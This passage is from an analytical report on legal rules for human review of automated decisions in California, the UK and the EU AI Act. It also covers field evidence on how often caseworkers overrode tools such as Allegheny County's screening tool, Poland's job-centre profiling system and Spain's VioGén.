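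The word "primarily" also narrows the bill. Another California Legislature analysis describes an earlier version that required an investigation whenever an employer used a system's output to "assist" in the decision. Under the narrower wording, an employer can argue that the score was one factor among several and so needs no reviewer. The change may have helped the bill to pass. Newsom had vetoed its predecessor, SB 7, in 2025 as overbroad, duplicative and potentially harmful to businesses, according to JD Supra's *Employer Guide to California's New Workplace Laws Coming in 2026 (and Beyond)*.

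The two Californian regimes may also interact in a way that hurts workers. A reviewer who investigates properly under SB 947 before a dismissal, and who has authority to change the outcome, probably counts as human involvement under the privacy regulations. The software would then no longer replace human decision-making, so the worker would have no right of appeal under section 7221.

### What replaced Article 22 in Britain

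The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of this "UK GDPR" with Articles 22A to 22D. According to the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles came into force on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. She describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework that relies on safeguards.

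Like Article 22, the new articles apply to solely automated decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. Article 22A counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. It does not define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Article 22D lets ministers, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened a consultation on new guidance in March 2026.

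The Act's separate rules for the intelligence services treat a decision as "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Parliament chose different words for everyone else, so an unused opportunity presumably does not count as meaningful involvement.

Article 22B keeps tighter limits for sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion, and biometric data that identifies someone. An organisation may base a solely automated significant decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Organisations also may not automate significant decisions on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for using data for listed purposes such as preventing crime.

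An organisation using other data no longer needs one of the old exceptions. A company like Uber could let software suspend a British driver over trip records or customer ratings before anyone had looked at the case, provided it had an ordinary legal basis for using the data and offered the safeguards. The Dutch authority fined Uber under EU rules for automating similar suspensions.

Article 22C lists four safeguards: the three from Article 22 (human intervention, a chance to make representations and a right to contest the decision) and information about the decision. It does not explicitly require the person who intervenes to understand the system or have authority to change the result. A court might well infer that authority, because a right to contest a decision would mean little if nobody could change it. California's regulations state it explicitly. Ministers could do the same in Britain,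 because Article 22D lets them add to the safeguards.

Under their own version of the rules, the police can withhold the four safeguards for reasons such as national security or protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This review takes place whether or not the person asks for it, and the person may not know that it has happened.

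According to Computer Weekly, Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee in November 2025 that the government's approach and the Act had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making". That is a fair description of the change to the prohibition, but less fair of the right to human intervention, which survives.

### An informed and independent reviewer

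The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, found the law inadequate in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. The report contains 20 recommendations and 39 conclusions, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). One of the committee's examples of harm is AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

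The committee concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement or intervention. According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), it argued that a person reviewing an automated outcome should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, the chief scientific adviser at a government department, was writing in a personal capacity and added that the reviewer also needs real permission, and the practical power, to act on that view in the time available.

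The independence the committee describes is mainly from the software, and authority to change a decision does not guarantee it. A reviewer can have full authority under California's section 7221 and still begin every review by reading the score. A fairly easy precaution, which none of the three regimes requires, would be to have reviewers read the person's evidence and form a provisional view before seeing the output.

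In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants the government to strengthen the UK GDPR's rules on automated decisions and create a single statutory body for AI. The body would be the central point of contact for concerns about AI and could punish wrongdoing. A reviewer who found a fault and was ignored at work would then have an obvious outside body to report it to.

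The government had two months to respond. The deadline has passed with no commitments, according to the campaign group Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

### The three regimes compared

| | California, section 7221 appeal | California, SB 947 | UK, Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Finance, housing, education, work and pay, healthcare; businesses only | Discipline and dismissal | Any with a legal or similarly significant effect |
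| When the reviewer acts | After the decision, on appeal | Before the decision takes effect | After the decision, on request |
| Understanding of the output | Required | Must investigate independently | Not specified |
| The person's own account | Reviewer must consider it | No specific duty reported | Organisation must allow representations |
| If the reviewer disagrees | Reviewer can change the decision | Employer may not use the output, under the bill as analysed | Not specified |
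| Duty to look for similar cases | None | None reported | None |
| Duty to report a fault | None | None reported | None |
| Duty to offer money | None | None reported | None |
| Applies from | 1 January 2027 for existing uses | 1 July 2027 | 5 February 2026 |

The British rules cover the most decisions but require the least of the reviewer. They would help the woman with the common name if she lived in Britain and software alone had refused her claim, because refusing a benefit has a legal effect. She could explain that the wages belonged to somebody else and ask for a human to intervene. California's rules require more of the reviewer but would not cover her claim.

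Section 7221 and Articles 22A to 22D do not require a reviewer to search for similar cases or report a fault. They do not prohibit it either, so whether it happens depends on the employer. California imposes some duties that concern whole systems. An executive must attest to the CPPA that the business has carried out the risk assessments the regulations require, and the agency can require the business to submit the full reports within 30 days. But section 7221 does not require the business to count successful appeals or to use them in those assessments.

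People who want compensation have to seek it outside the review. In the UK, they can sue under Article 82 of the UK GDPR. California's privacy statute generally lets individuals sue only over data breaches, but a borrower wrongly refused by a lender can send a sworn complaint to the CPPA, which must reply in writing with what it has done and why.

### Should a reviewer's authority stop at one file?

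A reviewer who only has to reconsider one decision can work quickly. An applicant who has lost a flat because of a wrong refusal needs an answer within the week, and a reviewer who first had to search the lender's whole database could not give one in time. Narrow duties also cost less, which matters if businesses would otherwise fight the rules or a governor would veto them.

Consistency is another reason to limit reviewers to individual decisions, because the cases they see are unrepresentative. Suppose that 200 of the lender's 2,000 refusals are wrong, and that 50 of the 80 people who appeal are among those 200. The reviewer would see an error rate of 62.5%, although the rate across all refusals is 10%. A reviewer who could loosen the lending threshold might do so because of those appeals, and approve many people who cannot repay. If several reviewers had this power, the threshold could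 depend on who had changed it last. It would also be hard to say who was responsible for the result, whereas under section 7221 the reviewer is responsible for the appeal and the business is responsible for the software.

However, consistency is also a reason not to limit reviewers to overturning only the decision under appeal. After the reviewer has corrected all 50 wrong refusals that were appealed, 150 people remain wrongly refused. If the same fault caused their refusals, the lender is treating identical applicants differently depending on whether they appealed. More accurate reviewers cannot fix this, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

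Responsibility is also less clear than it looks. The Joint Committee found that the companies that develop AI have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use it, which are often less able to spot risks or prevent harm. The lender's reviewer may be answerable for a fault in software that the lender bought and cannot alter. In a 2022 review of 41 policies that require human oversight, cited by Crick, the scholar Ben Green argued that such policies can reassure the public about flawed systems while asking people to do work they cannot do reliably.

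The arguments for narrow authority are good reasons not to let a single reviewer change the system, but they are much weaker against a duty to report suspected faults. Reporting a fault to a manager takes a minute, delays nobody's appeal and does not change the threshold. It also makes responsibility clearer, because the manager can no longer claim not to have known. A rule could also require the manager to reply, and to search for other cases once several reports describe the same fault. With only 80 appeals a year, this would add little work for the lender.

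## Whether reviewers use the power to override: field studies and experiments

California's appeal rules give reviewers explicit authority to overturn a decision, but the rules are too new for anyone to know how often reviewers will use it. Researchers have studied officials with similar power over older systems, and how often they used it varied widely. Staff at a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania rejected about a third of the software's strongest recommendations. Polish job centre staff changed fewer than one in 25 of the software's classifications, and Spanish police officers changed about one risk score in 20.

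Two opposite habits can make an override power useless. People with automation bias tend to follow a system's output even when available information shows it is wrong. This produces errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the software raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when someone acts on a false alarm. People with algorithm aversion tend to ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than their own judgment.

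### A faulty score in Allegheny County

Staff at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on county records about everyone connected with a call, including earlier welfare cases, criminal justice records and behavioural health data. One statistical model estimates the probability that the authorities will place a child outside the home after an investigation, and another estimates the probability of a further call about the same child. The software converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score for any child under either model.

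If any child has a placement score of 18 or more, the software labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", but a worker can still dismiss the call with a supervisor's approval.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that live database queries sometimes returned zero instead of the real value, so the model could miss a family's earlier contact with child welfare services. Workers had therefore seen some scores that were too low or too high, though usually only slightly.

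In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used the fault to test whether workers followed incorrect scores. They recalculated the score each call should have received and compared it with the one on the worker's screen. Workers who always followed the displayed score would investigate calls showing a 13 equally often, whether or not 13 was correct. The researchers excluded calls without a score, calls that the law required staff to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 calls up to December 2017.

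The workers considered more than the displayed score. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, and about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, since the county went on to accept more than half of the investigated cases with underestimated scores for services, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

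Among calls that should have carried the mandatory label, workers investigated roughly the same share regardless of the score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

The evidence on false alarms is weaker. Workers declined to investigate 34% of all calls that carried the mandatory label and 43% of those that carried it by mistake, although each refusal required a supervisor's approval. Among calls below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers discounted scores that were too high.

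The workers did take the tool into account. Before its launch they investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards 71%. The share of all calls they investigated stayed at around 45%, probably because the county investigates as many as it has staff for.

### What the call workers could see

Workers heard the calls and could open the county's records, which still held the correct history when the tool had read it as zero. Many had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access and experience probably contributed to the result, but a study of past decisions cannot separate their effects. It is also unclear whether staff hired after the launch would do as well.

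The fault was also not random, which complicates the comparison. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a second paper under the same main title, reanalysed a slightly different sample with 10,946 calls from after the launch. They compared calls with the same correct score, controlling for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the screen showed too low a score as when it showed the correct one. A low score alone would not be expected to prompt more investigations. But among investigated calls, those with underestimated scores also had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case, so they were probably more serious in ways that the correct score missed too. The workers were responding to the seriousness of the case and need not have noticed that the score was wrong.

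The same reanalysis found only 41 calls with a mistaken mandatory label. Workers seemed more likely to investigate these than similar calls without the label, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to anything. Fogliato and colleagues take this as a hint of automation bias, but the sample is too small to establish it. For example, a rate of 57% measured on 41 calls has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so it could not be statistically distinguished from 66%. There is therefore much better evidence that workers caught dangerous cases the tool had underrated than that they recognized its false alarms.

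The workers apparently did not realize that the tool had a fault. It displayed only a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have spotted the wrong zeros if it had also displayed the inputs. They also consider the possibility that workers would instead have trusted a neat summary and stopped opening the original records. The overrides protected individual children, but the queries kept returning zeros for other families. Good overrides can hide a fault because they prevent some of the bad outcomes that might lead someone to question the software. The county later fixed the fault and kept the tool.

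### Poland's job centres

In 2014, Poland introduced a profiling system that sorted unemployed people into three groups to decide what help they could get. People in the second group could apply for a wide range of training and subsidised work. People in the third had no right to any regular programme, and the special programmes meant for them hardly existed.

The software used 24 questions. It filled in eight from existing records, and a caseworker answered the other sixteen during an interview by choosing from fixed lists. A formula then added up points and proposed a group. The caseworker made the final choice, but *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) explains that it had to be justified only when it differed from the software's. The paper reports that staff corrected fewer than 4% of profiles. In early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's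 *Poland*, the share was just under 1%.

In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider each decision and feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a change they had made. That fear is consistent with the Dutch regulator's description of how Polish caseworkers were monitored.

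Some caseworkers influenced the result without using the override, by choosing answers during the interview that led the formula to the group they wanted. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), which draws on interviews, documents and statistics, calls these "invisible discretionary practices". They required no justification and left no correction in the log. The official override rate therefore understates how much staff affected the outcome, by an unknown amount, and the file did not show who had made the decision.

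Practice also varied among offices. In some, the computer effectively decided, while in others caseworkers treated its answer as one part of a wider assessment. The preprint *How Context Matters*, based on the same Polish system, sorts the influences on frontline oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Earlier research had concentrated on the mental limits that make people rely too much on software. A job centre can do little about those limits, but it can change how long an interview lasts and who has to sign a form.

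Even caseworkers willing to override the system could not have corrected its main flaw. Internal documents show that the ministry had set the formula to put 60% of unemployed people in the second group and 20% in each of the other two, without any statistical analysis of what people needed. It later changed the targets to 70% and 15%. The ministry estimated that this undisclosed change would affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people, which is more than the staff moved between groups through their corrections.

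Poland withdrew the system in 2019 for reasons unrelated to overrides. The Human Rights Commissioner had challenged it before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that an act of parliament, rather than a ministerial regulation, should have specified the data it used. The Supreme Audit Office had separately found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third group.

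### Spanish police and VioGén

VioGén estimates the risk that a man who has attacked his partner or former partner will do so again. A police officer answers questions about the assault, the aggressor and the victim, and a formula turns the answers into a risk level that determines what protection the woman receives. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers can raise the score by hand if they see a higher risk.

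A 2014 study found that officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same figure. The Eticas Foundation began this outside audit in 2021 with a victims' organisation, the Ana Bella Foundation. Eticas had offered the Spanish ministry a free, confidential internal audit several times from 2018, but the ministry did not act, so the auditors had to reverse-engineer the system. They did not interview a representative sample of victims and lawyers. Because the 95% figure is old and the audit only repeats it, the figure is a weaker basis for conclusions than the Allegheny data, which let researchers compare individual decisions with correct scores.

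According to an account of the audit findings in the AI Incident Database, officers raised the risk score even less often when they felt overworked. That is plausible, since earlier research links time pressure to overreliance on software. The auditors also worried that without clear instructions on when to intervene, different officers might give different scores to women in the same danger.

The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes a killing that followed a missed override. Lobna Hemid went to the police in Madrid in 2022 after her husband had beaten her. An officer clicked through 35 yes-or-no questions, the VioGén software rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Her husband later killed her. One death cannot show how often officers should have overruled the software, and another officer hearing the same account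 might have made the same judgement. But the officer had the power to raise the score and could have asked Hemid more questions.

Officers can only raise the VioGén score, so their power to override it is limited. If VioGén overrates the danger to one woman, an officer cannot lower the score to free protection for another. The restriction is defensible, because underestimating the risk can be fatal, while overestimating it mainly takes up police time. Allegheny's rule has a similar purpose, but a worker there can still dismiss a high-risk call by persuading a supervisor.

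| | Allegheny County | Poland | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Score from 1 to 20, sometimes with a "mandatory" label | One of three groups | Risk level |
| What staff could change | Could decide either way; dismissing a labelled call needed a supervisor's approval | Could choose another group, with a justification | Could raise the risk |
| How often they departed from it | Dismissed 34% of labelled calls | Below 4%; just under 1% in early figures | About 5% |
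| What happened to the system | County fixed the fault and kept the tool | Withdrawn in 2019 | Still in use; the Interior Ministry introduced a revised version in 2025 |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. The Allegheny figure covers only the calls on which the software gave its strongest advice, and staff had to dismiss some calls anyway because the hotline had limited capacity.

### Obstacles inside the organisation

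The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, published a briefing on what people need to supervise automated decision systems, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), the briefing recommends that operators be able to override decisions and act independently "without fear of repercussions". It also recommends that the system give them all the information they need to evaluate a decision, in an intuitive interface and in a form that can be explained. The briefing is advice and does not itself give caseworkers a right to any of this.

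Poland's system failed the test about repercussions most clearly. It required staff to give a justification only when they disagreed with the software. This rule tells managers why an employee rejected the software's advice, but it also makes agreement quicker for a busy caseworker and leaves a written record only of those who disagreed. An office could remove the imbalance by asking for a sentence of explanation in every case, although this would take more time from staff who were already short of it. It could instead check a random sample of decisions, including those in which staff agreed with the software.

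Allegheny shows that overrides can be frequent despite some friction, such as needing a supervisor's approval. A likely reason for the contrast with Poland is that the Allegheny supervisor decided at the time and shared responsibility for the result, whereas a Polish caseworker acted alone and might have to answer for it months later. This is a guess, because nobody has compared the two procedures directly.

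It is harder to judge from the outside whether reviewers had enough information. The Polish caseworkers interviewed people, so they had information that the formula lacked, but the ministry kept the scoring rules secret until a court forced disclosure. They could see that a result looked wrong for the person, but not which answer had caused it. The call workers in Allegheny had no explanation of the score either, but they had the raw records, which may be more useful when the inputs are wrong. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) asks for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk is high.

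### When people can adjust the answer

Experiments can measure whether the final answer is better after a person has adjusted it, which field studies usually cannot. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) describes an online experiment with 292 participants. Each participant had a prediction task and chose whether to take a recommendation from an algorithm or from another participant. One group had to delegate the prediction completely, while the other could adjust the recommendation before it became final.

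The working-paper version of *Putting a Human in the Loop* reports that, under full delegation, participants chose the algorithm over equally accurate human recommendations 66% of the time. The share was 7 percentage points higher among participants who could monitor and adjust the result, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust the worst recommendations than better ones.

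An organisation that wants people to accept its software therefore has a reason to offer an override even if the override makes the results worse. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an overview by psychologists, attributes the loss of accuracy partly to people's need to contribute. A reviewer may feel that they are not doing their job if they leave an answer unchanged.

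The experiment does not contradict the Allegheny findings, because the conditions were so different. The participants could not listen to a caller or consult county records, and they lacked years of practice, so they had little information or experience to guide their adjustments. Fogliato and colleagues review business studies that show a similar pattern. Managers' overrides of pricing and stock systems reduced overall performance, but store managers improved on the software when they knew about something it ignored, such as the cost of handling goods in the shop.

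Extra discretion can also allow a reviewer's own bias to affect decisions. Both Allegheny papers cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe research on judges in Maryland who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences.

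All of these systems produced a number or a category. Newer software can also write a fluent defence of its answer, but it is unclear whether this helps. Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can make people rely too much on a recommendation, and that asking people for their own judgement before showing them the recommendation has had mixed results. Having reviewers form a provisional view before they see the output, as suggested above for appeals, may therefore help less than hoped.

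### What an override rate can and cannot show

Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and reviewers override 400 of them, or 4%. The invented figures below show four ways this could happen.

| Situation | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, excellent reviewers | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Good software, poor reviewers | 400 | 100 | 300 | 600 |
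| Bad software, timid but accurate reviewers | 2,000 | 400 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Bad software, reviewers who override at random | 2,000 | 80 | 320 | 2,240 |

Anyone who knows only the override rate cannot distinguish these situations. Let *w* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override, and *m* the share of right outputs that they override. The override rate is *wh* + (1 − *w*)*m*, and the share of errors left after review is *w*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *w*)*m*. Review reduces errors only if *wh* is larger than (1 − *w*)*m*, that is, if more than half of all overrides are correct. In the second and fourth rows, most overrides are wrong, so the organisation would have made fewer errors without reviewers.

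A low override rate alone therefore does not prove that the software is good or that staff are passive. The rate does not count cases in which staff steer the result through the answers they enter, as in the Polish system. In the Spanish system, officers can only raise a score, so they cannot override one they notice is too high.

An override rate cannot be interpreted without other evidence. In Poland, the job centres' complaints and the accounts of fear and haste make reviewers' timidity a much better explanation for the low rate than excellent software. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal similarly looked for examples of what Uber's reviewers had done before calling their work symbolic. The best evidence compares how often reviewers override wrong outputs with how often they override correct ones. An organisation can get this evidence by planting known errors, as the Dutch regulator suggests,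 and the Allegheny fault provided it by accident.

Planting errors in child protection cases would be unethical if anyone acted on them, so an agency would have to use past cases or catch each error before it took effect. Checking real outcomes is also limited, because the county learned whether a family needed services only if it investigated. Nobody knows how many of the dismissed calls should have led to a visit.

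### Green's and Huq's alternatives

Ben Green's criticism of oversight policies, which came up in the British debate, is based on research of this kind. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that the vast majority of the evidence suggests people cannot reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. He also argues that such policies offer false reassurance and let vendors and policymakers shift responsibility to the reviewer.

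Green (2022) therefore proposes moving the burden to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for the decision and show evidence that its planned human oversight will work. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and could refuse approval. These requirements would give the individual reviewer no new power.

Allegheny is a partial exception to Green's reading of the evidence. Call workers in a real agency, making decisions with serious consequences, protected many children from scores that were too low. But Green's claim is about reliability, and the case gives little reason to expect that reviewers will catch false alarms, or that staff without the same records and training would do as well. The case also supports his demand for evidence about each setting. A county that had to justify its oversight plan could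 cite the workers' access to the original files, and would have a reason not to remove that access later to save time.

Approval in advance would probably not have caught the fault, because it arose in the live queries. A model can perform well on historical data and still receive wrong inputs once it is in use. Green's scheme would need continued checks after adoption to catch such faults. The scheme would have been more useful in Poland, where the ministry could hardly have justified fixing group sizes in advance without studying anyone's needs. The Polish parliament did approve profiling, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that nobody had told legislators about the target proportions. Democratic approval would have to cover the formula and its purpose as well as the law that authorises it.

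In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejects accuracy, participation, reason-giving and effects on other people as justifications for a general right to a human decision. He thinks a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" would usually better address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination. A risk score is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match what happens. For example, of 100 children with an estimated 30% risk of placement outside the home, about 30 should later be placed.

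After Allegheny County launched its screening tool, it accepted 21% of investigated cases for services, up from 18%, and connected another 23% to an existing case, up from 19%. The tool therefore seems to have helped workers choose which calls to investigate, despite its faulty queries. Repairing the queries corrected the scores for all later calls, including those handled by tired or new workers, which individual overrides could not have done.

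But a right to a calibrated score would have been of little use to a family while nobody knew the score was wrong. Somebody has to monitor calibration and have the authority to act on the result. Until somebody did, the workers were the families' only protection. Even a calibrated score covers only the outcomes the model predicts. Allegheny's tool predicts placements and repeat calls, but the worker has to decide whether this call warrants a visit, and may know that a colleague visited the family last week.

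Fogliato and colleagues estimate that if the tool had made the decisions alone, with the same number of investigations, it would have selected 66% of calls involving black children and 51% of other calls for investigation. With workers deciding, the figures were 62% and 53%, so the gap was 9 percentage points instead of 15. The gap had also been 9 points before the county introduced the tool. Huq could reply that the larger gap might be correct, since the true risks in the two groups may differ. The outcome data needed to settle the matter were shaped by people's earlier decisions about whom to report and whom to investigate.

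## The EU AI Act: stopping a system and getting it changed

The call workers in Allegheny County could overrule a wrong score but could not repair the queries that produced it. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems by risk, covers both problems. A person must be able to override a high-risk system's output and halt the system, and the companies that use and supply it must suspend and correct it when it endangers people. These duties do not apply yet, and because they fall on companies, they give the reviewer little power over what those companies do.

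A system is high-risk if its intended purpose appears in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Some regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. The annex includes software that ranks job applicants and software that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. The Act still might not cover the name-matching software that refused the woman her unemployment pay, because its definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules people wrote.

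### Application dates after the Digital Omnibus

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act for the first time, through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR is separate and still under negotiation.

The main rules on high-risk systems were due to apply to those listed in Annex III from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 as the date for regulated products. The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures.

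A system already on the market on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. But a company could still be using a 2026 hiring tool in 2031 without any obligations under these rules. The exemption also gives the tool's vendor a reason to avoid major repairs, since a thorough redesign could bring the tool under the Act.

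### A stop button and the authority to press it

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to give the people who oversee them certain abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar.

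Article 14 governs how the provider builds the product. A tool with a working stop button would satisfy it even if the deployer's managers had forbidden staff to use it. Article 26 partly closes this gap by requiring the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. It does not specify what they need authority to do, and it leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. A court might well read the two articles together and conclude that overseers need authority to do everything Article 14 makes technically possible.

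*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) argues that both laws say too little about the quality of human oversight. Under the GDPR, people affected by a decision must rely on whichever reviewer the organisation supplies. Levitina wants organisations to assess their reviewers' skills and performance as well as the software. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not protect an overseer from reprisal for stopping a system, although the Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report infringements.

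Article 14 gives human checkers a binding role only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. The deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt if the law considers the requirement disproportionate.

### A hiring tool that marks people down

Suppose a retailer buys a tool that scores applicants for shop jobs from 0 to 100, and shortlists everyone who scores at least 70. Of 3,000 applicants, 600 make the list. The tool takes 12 points off anyone who has been out of work for more than a year, whatever the reason. The deduction affects 400 applicants, mostly women who had been looking after children. Without it, 90 of the 400 would have reached 70. These figures are invented.

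A recruiter reading applications below the cut-off finds a former shop manager with a score of 61. She uses the power described in Article 14 to override the tool and shortlists the woman. Over the next few days she finds five similar cases and begins to suspect a pattern.

She can interrupt the tool if the retailer has authorised her to, but the retailer has the duty to suspend it. Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend use if it has reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff follow the instructions. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator responsible for the product, without undue delay. The retailer does not need proof, so six well-documented cases might be enough.

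After a "serious incident", such as a death or a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights, the deployer must also immediately notify first the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This duty is only to notify, but an incident that serious would usually reveal a risk that requires suspension too.

Whether the retailer must stop using the tool can depend on the type of fault. A penalty that falls mainly on women is probably sex discrimination, so fundamental rights are clearly at stake. If the tool misread CVs laid out in two columns, just as many qualified people might lose their interviews, but the retailer could argue that no fundamental right was involved. It would then be free to keep using the tool.

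The vendor has to repair the system. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes, together with any deployer that reported it. Here, the vendor could remove the penalty or retrain the model, then run the new version on past applications. It would need to check that the 90 applicants now pass and that nobody else's score has changed without good reason before releasing the correction to every customer. Providers must also keep a system and a plan for monitoring their products after sale, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes, so similar reports from other shops should reach the same engineers.

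| Who | Power or duty | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Can override a score, or interrupt the tool if the retailer allows it | One applicant, or the retailer's use of the tool |
| Retailer | Must suspend the tool and report a suspected risk | The retailer's use of the tool |
| Vendor | Must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaches the Act | Every customer |
| Market surveillance authority | Can order correction, withdrawal or recall | The national market |

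The recruiter's overrides have helped six people. The other 84 remain rejected, and these articles do not require the retailer to reopen their applications, even after the vendor has confirmed the fault. If the retailer controls the tool's logs, it must keep them for at least six months, so the 84 can be searched for if somebody orders it in time.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

The vendor's correction could take weeks, but the recruiter could quickly lower the cut-off from 70 to 58 on the retailer's settings page. That would shortlist all 90 people, but it would also admit, say, 500 applicants without a career break who scored between 58 and 69, nearly doubling the list to 1,190. The unfairness would remain, because an applicant with a break would still need to be 12 points better than one without.

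The change might also make the retailer a provider. Under *Article 25*, a deployer that makes a "substantial modification" takes on the provider's obligations, and the modified system needs a new conformity assessment. This assessment is the check, before sale, that a system meets the high-risk requirements, and vendors of hiring tools carry it out themselves. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

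Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, uses a hiring tool to show how unclear the boundary of a "substantial modification" is. In the example, a retailer adapts a tool for ranking outside applicants so that it also assesses employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis. Together, these changes are likely to be a substantial modification. Schnurr leaves open whether smaller changes would count, such as using the tool for more types of job, retraining it on newer applications, or adjusting the scoring weights and lowering the cut-off through the vendor's settings page. Changing these settings can alter the risks even if the code and training data stay the same.

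The answer depends heavily on what the vendor wrote in its original assessment. If the vendor had tested cut-offs between 50 and 80 and documented the results, it would have foreseen a change to 58. If it had assessed only 70, the retailer would be taking a legal risk. A recruiter's freedom to adjust the tool may therefore depend on a technical file she has never seen. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the assessment, which determines who has to pay for reassessment later.

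In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the question. Schnurr suggests lists of changes that do and do not count, as regulators already provide for medical devices. The paper comes from CERRE, a think tank that received support or input for the paper's series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. These companies presumably have an interest in which changes count, but Schnurr's examples are useful regardless.

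When a deployer becomes the new provider of a system, the original provider must supply it with technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give it targeted access for testing. The Omnibus spelled out these duties and made breaches punishable by fines. The duties would help a large retailer with its own engineers, but a small employer probably could not use the access.

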